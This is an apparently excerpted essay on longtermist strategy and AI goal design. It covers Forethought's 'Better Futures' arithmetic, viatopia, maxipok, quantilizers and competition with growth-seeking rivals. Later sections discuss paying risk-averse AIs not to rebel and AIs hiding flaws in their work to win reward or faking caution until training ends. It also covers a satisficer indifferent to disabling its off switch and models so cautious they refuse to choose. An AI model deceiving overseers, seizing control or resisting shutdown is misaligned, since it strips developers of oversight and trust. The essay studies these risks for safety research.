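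To assess how much could be gained by improving acceptable futures, MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, multiplies the chance of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value by the average value of the future if we do, as a share of the best feasible one. He suggests 80% for the first number and 10% for the second, as an illustration close to his own views.

Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and surviving futures are worth 10% of the best possible future. The expected value is then 8% of the best (0.8 × 0.1). Removing all risk would raise it to 10%, and so would raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% (0.8 × 0.125). Making every surviving future the best one would raise expected value to 80%, a gain of 72 percentage points, compared with 2 from removing all risk.

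| Chance of survival | Value given survival | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from making surviving futures the best | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |
| 20% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |

The difference between the two gains always equals the chance of survival minus the value given survival, so improving quality offers the larger total gain whenever the chance of survival is the higher number. The last row shows the reverse case. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025), the forum post that introduced the essays, acknowledges that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely.

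Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) adds that a world which needed saving is probably worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, it has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and the future is worth 1%. When someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that the world is badly run is 0.38/(0.38 + 0.02) = 95%. The future they saved is therefore worth only 1.9% of the best on average, compared with 10% across the two cases before we knew the world needed saving.

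The model leaves out the chance of survival after this century. Forethought assumes that nobody today can affect that chance, so it lowers the value of both kinds of work equally and does not change how they compare. But Ord's plan for existential security depends on building institutions that protect many later centuries. If such institutions are possible, the model undervalues work on them.

MacAskill also expects work on the future's quality to attract less attention than work on survival, because hardly anyone wants to die but few people worry about subtle moral mistakes thousands of years away. He estimates that Americans would together pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. He concludes that existential risk can stay high only if there is a major failure of rationality. Rohin Shah replied that such failures are normal, since people spend more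 on their local sports teams than on research into aging. If Shah is right, work on survival may stay neglected too.

### Good scores with a poor product

Forethought defends giving a low figure, such as 10%, to a future that avoids every obvious disaster. It suggests that value may be a product of several factors instead of a sum, so one bad factor can greatly reduce the total. A person with close friends and plenty of money may still have a poor life because of chronic pain. A future civilization might be rich, peaceful and free but treat conscious digital beings as property. Or it might fill space with blissful minds that lack knowledge and friendship, which would be a serious flaw if those things matter.

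If five factors each score 0.8 out of 1, their average is 0.8 but their product is 0.33. If four of them score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, the average is still 0.74 but the product is 0.07.

| Number of factors | Product if each scores 0.95 | Product if each scores 0.8 | Average product if scores are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
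| 10 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.001 |

The last column assumes that each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the others. With five factors, a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half that much.

The model illustrates how a future can disappoint, but it can't measure how likely that is. The result depends heavily on the number of factors, which nobody knows. It also assumes that the scores are independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital beings well may make other decisions well too. If all five scores always moved together, the average product would be 0.17, more than five times as high. In the other direction, a critic noted that the scores never fall below zero, although a future full of suffering could be worse than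 extinction.

Humanity could still reach a near-best future even if the target is narrow. Forethought compares such a future to an island, which a crew with good navigation can find even if it is small and only some of them are aiming for it. People might come to agree on what is best, or those who know might trade with the rest. The low figure therefore also depends on the claim that neither is likely to be enough, which MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend in a separate essay.

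### Viatopia

MacAskill thinks we should assume that we have almost no idea what the best future would look like, so he doesn't conclude that people should choose one now and head for it. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) instead proposes aiming for a halfway stage from which society can be expected to reach something close to the best future. Similarly, a teenager with no career plans can still benefit from a good education, and lost hikers can climb to higher ground before they know which way to go.

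Forethought contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which fixes an ideal society in advance and has a poor record, and with "protopianism", which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. Viatopia would have things that help a society whatever its goals, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It would also keep many futures possible and let better arguments win over time. Ord's long reflection is one version of viatopia.

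Viatopia is a good-enough position from which to pursue a very demanding goal. This makes it a third kind of aim, distinct from both an ideal and a minimum standard for outcomes. It differs from an ideal because nobody is meant to stay there. It resembles a threshold in that a society is either on track or not, and one that is on track doesn't also need to be pleasant, equal or rich. But whereas any future that avoids catastrophe passes maxipok's threshold, viatopia's threshold applies to a society's ability to find and reach a near-best future, so a comfortable society that has stopped asking moral questions fails.

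*Viatopia and Buy-In* suggests that a process of continued reflection could appeal even to people who don't share the demanding goal of doing better than an acceptable future. It describes most people as "satisficers", who are content once their main needs are met, and argues that advanced AI could easily meet those needs while reflection continues. Satisfied people may not object to this process, but they may not do much to protect it either.

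The threshold is still vague because Forethought doesn't say how likely a near-best future must be before a society counts as on track. It argues that protopianism can't settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow down to gain wisdom and security. Viatopia doesn't settle this either, since its list includes both abundance and safety. The list also includes enough stability that people can't easily overturn viatopia's institutions. This stability is a kind of permanence, so a society that wants to keep its options open would have to decide how much of it to accept.

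### Is the target Bostrom's rule?

A commenter on the EA Forum, a website for people interested in effective altruism, objected that *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against a stronger version of maxipok than Bostrom's. Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can't be true or false and should be judged by how often it is good advice. The paper disputes the claim that maxipok should guide nearly every impartial person's most important decisions. This claim requires a very strong form of Dichotomy, which the commenter doubted Bostrom ever held.

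MacAskill and Assadi openly replace the original claim with a more precise one. They have some grounds for this, because Bostrom once wrote that total utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Still, showing that a rule sometimes fails is weaker than showing that people should stop using it.

The commenter found a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. Most permanent changes for the worse might leave the future with less than 10% of the value it would otherwise have had, and so would count as existential catastrophes. An even division of space between good and bad groups would be an exception, but exceptions might be rare enough for maxipok to remain a good guide.

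Much of this disagreement depends on how bad an outcome must be to count as a "catastrophe". Forethought counts a future as a near-total loss only if it is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. By the commenter's standard, a permanent change that cut the future to 5% of its potential would be a catastrophe, and preventing it would be ordinary work on existential risk. Under a broad enough definition, nearly everything MacAskill recommends counts as maxipok. But adopting that definition would matter in practice, because people who think of existential risk as extinction and AI takeover would have to widen their work considerably.

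### Finding something useful to do

The same commenter argued that people need a better rule before they give up a useful one. MacAskill and Assadi suggest working on "grand challenges", which they define as events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their examples include the rights of digital beings, the ownership of space and the institutions in place when advanced AI arrives. This rule is harder to apply than maxipok, because estimating a 0.1% change in the value of the future is harder than recognizing a threat to everyone's life. MacAskill and Assadi don't show that people who tried to follow the new rule would do better on average.

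Maxipok is also easier to agree on. As another commenter observed, the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should become permanent. Some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals avoid this difficulty, such as a temporary ban on claiming resources in space or a treaty that lapses unless countries renew it. For these, countries need to agree only that it is too early to decide.

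Other proposals could easily backfire. Ben West pointed out in a reply to MacAskill's forum post that giving digital beings rights might protect them from harm but could also disempower humans, whom they would soon outnumber. West thought preventing extinction often seems one of the most reliable ways to help humanity flourish. MacAskill acknowledged that any particular attempt to improve the future might be unreliable, and had already written that if his argument fails, it probably fails on this point.

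Forethought gives three reasons for this caution. A single company or country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for space or for the rights of AI systems usually need laws, often international ones. Some of these questions will arise only after AI has greatly changed the world, so early work may prove irrelevant. AI safety took many years to become an established field, and superintelligence may arrive before a new field has time to grow. MacAskill replies that work on AI safety and biological risks also looked hopeless a decade ago and became practical because people kept at it. That is a good reason to try, but it doesn't show that these problems will turn out the same way. MacAskill claims only that improving quality is in the same range of importance as improving survival, even though he calculates that its scale is 36 times as large.

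### Ranking whole futures

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes a more basic objection, aimed at the Saturation View. The institute, which trains and funds people who build AI, argues that no theorist can work out which future is best. John Stuart Mill held that people discover good ways of living through "experiments in living", and much of what they learn stays with particular families, trades and communities. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", so anyone who ranks distant futures has to assume answers that the people living in them have yet to find. On this account, variety is valuable because it helps people discover what is worth wanting, and a formula that gives points for variety misses why it is valuable.

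A reader asked whether this meant nobody should theorize about the future. Cosmos Institute answered that arguing for a vision is fine, but it objects to putting one's preferences into a formula and presenting the result "as if it was derived rather than chosen". MacAskill had already partly addressed this objection. Forethought states that the structure of the Saturation View comes from moral judgments, and doesn't ask anyone to accept the view outright.

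The objection also has less force against viatopia than against the arithmetic. Viatopia relies on free discussion and on keeping many ways of life possible, much as Mill recommended. The arithmetic's claim that a surviving future would be worth 10% of the best requires comparing it with a future that, according to MacAskill, we can hardly imagine. The comparison can still guide decisions if the true figure is well below the chance of survival. Someone who rejects the comparison altogether can still want to prevent irreversible mistakes and let later generations decide, but has no reason to believe that this is 36 times as important as keeping those generations alive.

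## How far the argument for modest AI goals carries over to strategy

A designer gives an AI system a modest goal mainly because the stated goal may be wrong and the system may pursue it too well. This reasoning applies only partly to long-term strategy. People who plan for the long-term future may also be wrong about what is valuable, which may be a reason to settle for an acceptable future. But a civilization differs from a machine in what counts as ordinary behavior, in the rivals it faces and in its ability to change its mind.

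### Errors in the goal

The optimizer's curse makes the option with the highest estimated value look better than it is, and it applies as much to plans for civilization as to a robot's actions. Suppose planners can settle for an acceptable future that they know is worth 10. They can also choose from ten ambitious plans, each truly worth 8, but their estimates of these plans have a standard error of 5. On average, the best-looking plan will seem to be worth 8 + 1.54 × 5 = 15.7, so they will usually choose it and get 8 instead of 10.

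An automated search can compare far more options than planners can, so its overestimates are larger. Planners can also ask why one plan looks so much better than the rest, whereas a maximizer picks it without asking. But planners get much less feedback. A developer can check a sample of a model's answers against a trusted standard, while planners can't test a long-term strategy on a few civilizations before adopting it.

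To apply Smith and Winkler's correction, planners would need to know how widely the plans' true values vary compared with the errors in their estimates. If the two vary equally, each estimate keeps half its weight. If the errors vary three times as widely, it keeps a tenth. MacAskill's claim that surviving futures differ enormously in value is a reason to trust the estimates, but his claim that we have almost no idea what the best future looks like is a reason to discount them heavily. Someone who accepts both claims has a good reason to improve the estimates before committing to a plan, which is part of the purpose of viatopia.

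Marklund and colleagues relate the design of AI objectives to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one party sets incentives for another whose actions it can't fully observe. People who choose their own future are both parties, so they can notice when a plan meets its official target but makes their lives worse. If they hand the plan to an institution or an AI system that pursues the target as written, they lose this advantage and their problem becomes much more like the AI designer's.

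### When ordinary behavior is dangerous

A quantilizer is safe only if the ordinary actions it draws on do little harm. That is a reasonable assumption for a robot making coffee, but it may be false for a civilization. MacAskill's illustrative figures include a 20% chance of losing nearly everything this century. If that is the risk of carrying on as usual, a civilization that perfectly imitated its past would still face it. Quantilizing its policies with *q* = 0.5 could raise the risk to 40%, and with *q* = 0.2 Taylor's bound would allow a risk of up to 100%.

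A modest aim can therefore require unusual behavior. Suppose the ordinary risk is 0.2% a year, which adds up to about 18% over a century. An untried policy might double the risk for five years and then end it, for a total of about 2%. Under maxipok, the untried policy is clearly better, but a quantilizer based on past policies would hardly ever choose it.

Humanity's survival so far isn't reliable evidence that its usual policies are safe, because people can only read a history in which someone survived to write it, however high the risk was. Unusual policies may also be dangerous, and nobody has a record of their effects. Planners therefore have to argue for the safety of each policy and can't rely on a general rule of staying close to normal.

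AI systems can have the same problem. A quantilizer that helped run an AI company would choose from the actions such companies ordinarily take. If they ordinarily cut corners on safety to keep up with their rivals, the quantilizer would too.

### Competing with actors who want more

A satisficer may build a maximizer because its rule doesn't forbid doing so. A contented society can do the same, but it can also lose its position to a rival that was never contented. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this second danger in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (July 2025). He imagines a world where AI has replaced human labor and people have solved the technical problem of aligning it, and asks whether good values could still lose to "locust-like" ones, which favor growth and power for their own sake.

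A small difference in growth rates, if it lasts, is enough for a small group to catch up with a much larger one. Suppose a contented group starts with 99% of all resources and grows by 1% a year, while a locust-like group starts with 1% and grows by 2%. The second group catches up in about 470 years.

The contented group could copy its rival's methods, grow just as fast and later spend the proceeds on what it values. This is called strategy stealing. It works less well for a group that cares about what happens along the way, because people who want to be happy or prevent suffering now have to spend resources that a locust-like group can invest. It also works less well for a group of satisficers, who have no reason to go on copying once they have enough.

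A commenter on the talk was less worried, thinking it about 80% likely that defense would be easier than attack in space and putting the expected loss from leaving locust-like groups entirely alone at about 20%. If defense is easier, a group can keep what it already holds, but how much it holds still depends on how fast it expanded. The commenter agreed that people would need serious safeguards if attack might be easier.

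Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least from locust-like groups, despite the risks of enforcing it. Enforcing that restraint pulls a modest society back toward the open-ended effort it wanted to avoid. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that an AI that wants to defend even one thing until the end of time will want the universe's resources for defenses, in case distant aliens arrive in millions of years. A society that insisted on being safe from every possible rival would have the same reason to keep arming. To remain modest, it has to accept some chance of losing, or reach an agreement that limits its rivals along with itself.

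### Changing course later

Much of the strategic case for settling for an acceptable society depends on being able to improve it later. Suppose an ambitious plan has a 30% chance of being based on the right values, and is worth 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Its expected value is 0.3. An acceptable society is worth 0.1, but has a probability *r* of later discovering and adopting the best plan, which would make it worth 1. Its expected value is *r* + 0.1 × (1 − *r*), which is higher than 0.3 if *r* is more than about 22%. If the society can never change, it is worth only 0.1 and the ambitious plan is better.

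People can usually tolerate some change in their values, but a maximizer with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent changes to that goal. So a modest AI goal is valuable largely because it may leave people free to correct the system. A threshold doesn't guarantee that freedom, because a satisficer that expects to reach its threshold either way is indifferent to whether it disables its off switch. The designer therefore has to secure human control by other means, while a society that accepts a good-enough outcome for a time needs to protect only its own ability to reconsider.

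### Is there more than a practical reason to settle?

All these reasons for settling are instrumental, since they apply only when trying for the best is likely to go wrong or to close off something better. Some philosophers have defended settling even when neither is likely.

Consequentialism is the view that an act's rightness depends on how good its results are, and it usually requires the best act available. In *Satisficing consequentialism* (Pettit and Slote, 1984), Michael Slote argues that an act can be right if its results are good enough, even when a better act is available. In one example, the gods grant a dead warrior a single wish for the family left behind, and the warrior asks that they be comfortably well off. The warrior could have asked for more without giving anything up, yet most people wouldn't say that the warrior had done wrong. Philip Pettit replies that there can be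 good reasons to follow a policy of satisficing, but that satisficing without one is irrational.

A more damaging objection, from Bradley's *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), is that every version of the view permits people to make things worse. Suppose doctors are about to cure 20 patients, and 10 cures would count as good enough. On this view, someone who prevents 10 of the cures does nothing wrong, because the result is still good enough. Bradley argues that adding a condition about personal sacrifice doesn't solve the problem.

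Later defenders limit how much effort morality can demand rather than how good the results must be, and require people to do as much good as they can with whatever effort they make. This forbids interfering with the doctors, since leaving them alone takes no more effort. But it is oddly harsh on generous people. Suppose the required effort would save 20 lives, and someone makes twice that effort and saves 35 when the same effort could have saved 36. On this view, the person who saves 35 acts wrongly, but someone who makes only the required effort and saves 20 does not.

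Bradley's objection describes a real defect in AI designs. A satisficer with a threshold of ten cures would be free to prevent the other ten, and an agent with a narrow target band around ten would have to prevent them. Appealing to limits on effort doesn't answer the objection for AI, because those limits are meant to protect people from excessive demands, and a designer has no such reason to excuse a machine from doing its job. Long-term planners can appeal to them, since people may be entitled to keep some of their time and money for themselves. But this limits how much they must do for the future, and doesn't make a mediocre future as good as an excellent one.

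So designers and planners can both meet Pettit's standard without Slote's stronger claim. Planners who settle for less because ambition is risky know their reason, and can stop when the risk has passed. But an AI system with a threshold doesn't automatically share its designer's reason for setting one. To stay modest as it reasons, it must either share the designer's doubts about the goal or have a goal that a modest outcome fully satisfies.

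### Paying an AI to cooperate

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, is based on the idea that an AI with modest wants might accept a reliable payment instead of trying to seize control. The paper proposes risk aversion as a failsafe alongside other safety training. MacAskill thus recommends modest ambitions for AIs while recommending high ones for humanity.

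Suppose a system with unintended goals thinks a rebellion would have a 50% chance of winning it the whole universe and would otherwise leave it with nothing. If the system is risk-neutral, so that its utility rises in proportion to its resources, and is certain the developers will keep their promise, they must offer it more than half the universe not to rebel. If it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will keep their promise, they must offer more than 98%.

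A risk-averse system with a utility of 1 − e^(−α*w*), where *w* is its wealth in dollars and α measures its aversion to risk, is much cheaper. Let *s* be the chance it gives a rebellion, *t* its trust that the developers will pay, and *x* the payment. It prefers to cooperate when

*t* × (1 − e^(−α*x*)) > *s*,

which means that *x* must be greater than −ln(1 − *s*/*t*)/α. When α is 0.01, *s* is 50% and *t* is 51%, the payment is the $394 mentioned earlier, or about ten cents a day if the system discounts future income by 10% a year.

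| Risk aversion, α | Chance of successful rebellion | Trust in payment | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 51% | $3,932 |
| 0.000001 | 50% | 51% | $3.9 million |
| 0.01 | 50% | 49% | no payment is enough |
| 0.01 | 60% | 51% | no payment is enough |

Developers can guard against misjudging a system's risk aversion by offering it more money. Developers who pay 100 times what they think necessary are still safe if the system is 100 times less risk-averse than they believe. But a larger offer won't help if the system doesn't trust them to pay, because it will turn down any sum once it considers a successful rebellion more likely than payment. Forethought therefore puts great weight on keeping promises to AI systems, starting during training, and on public commitments that a system could verify.

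A system can also be too risk-averse. Suppose it could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of waiting for the $394. If α is 0.01, it waits. If α is 0.1, the theft has an expected utility of about 0.63, while a payment it thinks it has a 51% chance of receiving can't be worth more than 0.51. Again, offering a larger payment wouldn't prevent the theft, but raising the system's trust above 63% would.

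The same preferences give some protection against bribery. A system that is 51% sure of getting its $394 will refuse an outsider's offer of the whole universe if it thinks the outsider is at most 50% likely to keep the promise. This protection depends on the developers being more credible than the outsider, and they might not be if the outsider had stolen the system and could pay at once.

People trying to reach a secure future could use such deals to get more than obedience from AI systems. Forethought considers a task, such as settling a question in safety research, that would lower a system's chance of successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral system would want almost 2% of the universe as payment, while a system with α at 0.01 would want $1.99. Developers could also pay a system to reveal goals they did not intend it to have.

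### If the AI wants more than it admits

Redwood Research proposes giving an AI the things it wants that are easy to provide, which depends on finding out what those things are. Redwood compares such wants to hunger, which makes people lie or steal when they have no honest way to eat but is otherwise compatible with being good. For example, an AI that wants high scores on its tasks might hide flaws in its work to get them. It has less reason to do so if it receives the top score whenever the developers don't catch it undermining them.

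Developers would learn what the AI wants by offering it choices, looking for a guaranteed reward that it finds about as attractive as a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. Redwood's author tried this twice on Claude Opus 4.6, with little success. The model generally denied having preferences. In one attempt it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, with another $5 if it completed the task, and in the other it rejected both options. A summary of its reasoning suggested that it saw reward-seeking as something its developers wouldn't want. An AI that did want things its developers disliked might deny it for the same reason.

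Redwood also worries about an AI whose motivation is 90% easily satisfied desires and 10% ambition. Once the easily satisfied desires are met, the ambition may direct nearly everything it does. But the AI could still lose the rewards that meet those desires if it rebelled and failed. Suppose those rewards are worth 0.9 to it, fully achieving its ambition is worth 0.1, and a successful rebellion would secure both while a failed one would secure neither. If it is 90% sure of receiving the rewards for cooperating, cooperation is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it rebels only if its chance of success is above 81%. That threshold would be 90% without the ambition and 9% with the weights reversed.

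These figures cap the ambition's value. If the AI instead valued each star it controlled as much as all its wants that take few resources to satisfy, a one-in-a-billion chance of gaining ten billion stars would be enough to make it rebel. *If Anyone Builds It* expects any AI with many complicated goals to have at least one such open-ended want. A diver with enough oxygen stops wanting more, but people who also want to improve the world can always find more to do, so their wants as a whole are never satisfied.

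An unsatisfied AI won't necessarily rebel, since it may have too much to lose. The argument is strongest for a superintelligence that could take everything at almost no risk, but the bargain fails in that case. Such an AI could still harm us even if it were easy to satisfy by cosmic standards, because if it wanted only a few solar systems, it would probably take ours first.

Thornley and MacAskill think that training can restrict the open-ended wants themselves. An AI that valued each extra paperclip equally, and knew that money could buy paperclips, would be risk-neutral about money. So if training makes it reliably cautious about money, it must no longer value each extra paperclip equally, unless it has become irrational or badly misinformed. They offer this as a conjecture, and it assumes that the caution is real. An AI with large ambitions might fake caution until training was over.

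### Whether training can produce cautious AI

Forethought calls training a quantilizer an open problem, but ordinary training methods can make a language model more averse to risk. However, developers can feasibly train it only on small gambles, and a chance to seize control would be an enormous one.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it with imaginary prizes far larger than the world economy. Before training, it chose the cautious option, labeled "Cooperate", about 2% of the time. The best methods raised this to 70%, which Zhang and colleagues call encouraging but insufficient. If a system rebelled in 30% of such cases, and each choice were independent, it would have a 97% chance of rebelling at least once in ten opportunities.

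Describing a cautious character to a model may help it apply caution more widely. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of an agent that is risk-averse but "not timid", and trained four models to behave as if they had read them. They then tested the models on questions in other forms, such as acting through a software tool or dividing a budget. The best versions of the two Qwen models chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. On the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and got every close decision wrong, and all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

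Without such training, models seem to be moving the other way. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered OpenAI models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Many recent models treated each choice as an expected-value calculation and gave little weight to what was at stake, including legal limits. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, though its answers varied more with how the question was presented, and Claude Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose.

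The trend matters for the bargain because nobody can offer risk-neutral systems enough to make them accept it. But a model's choices about tokens may not reveal what it would do with a real chance of power. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only lotteries with even odds, and they acknowledge that behavior in lotteries may not predict behavior in tasks that matter for safety.

### The wrong preferences for a planner

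The preferences that make an AI cheap to pay would be terrible ones for people deciding humanity's future to have. With α at 0.01, no gain can add more than 1 to utility, but a loss of 2,000 units reduces it by about 485 million. An agent that valued the whole world this way would give up a near-certainty of any amount of good to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that loss. Forethought warns that an AI with these preferences about human welfare might refuse instructions that would almost certainly help people greatly. Such an AI might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a small chance of a worse fate.

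This is the moral view discussed earlier, on which value has a low ceiling and no floor. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximizing welfare. They want a system to be cautious with its own wealth but to take whatever risks its employers choose with the employers' wealth. Hedge funds already do something similar when they pay cautious traders bonuses that reward bolder bets with the fund's money. The employers would still have to decide how much risk to take.
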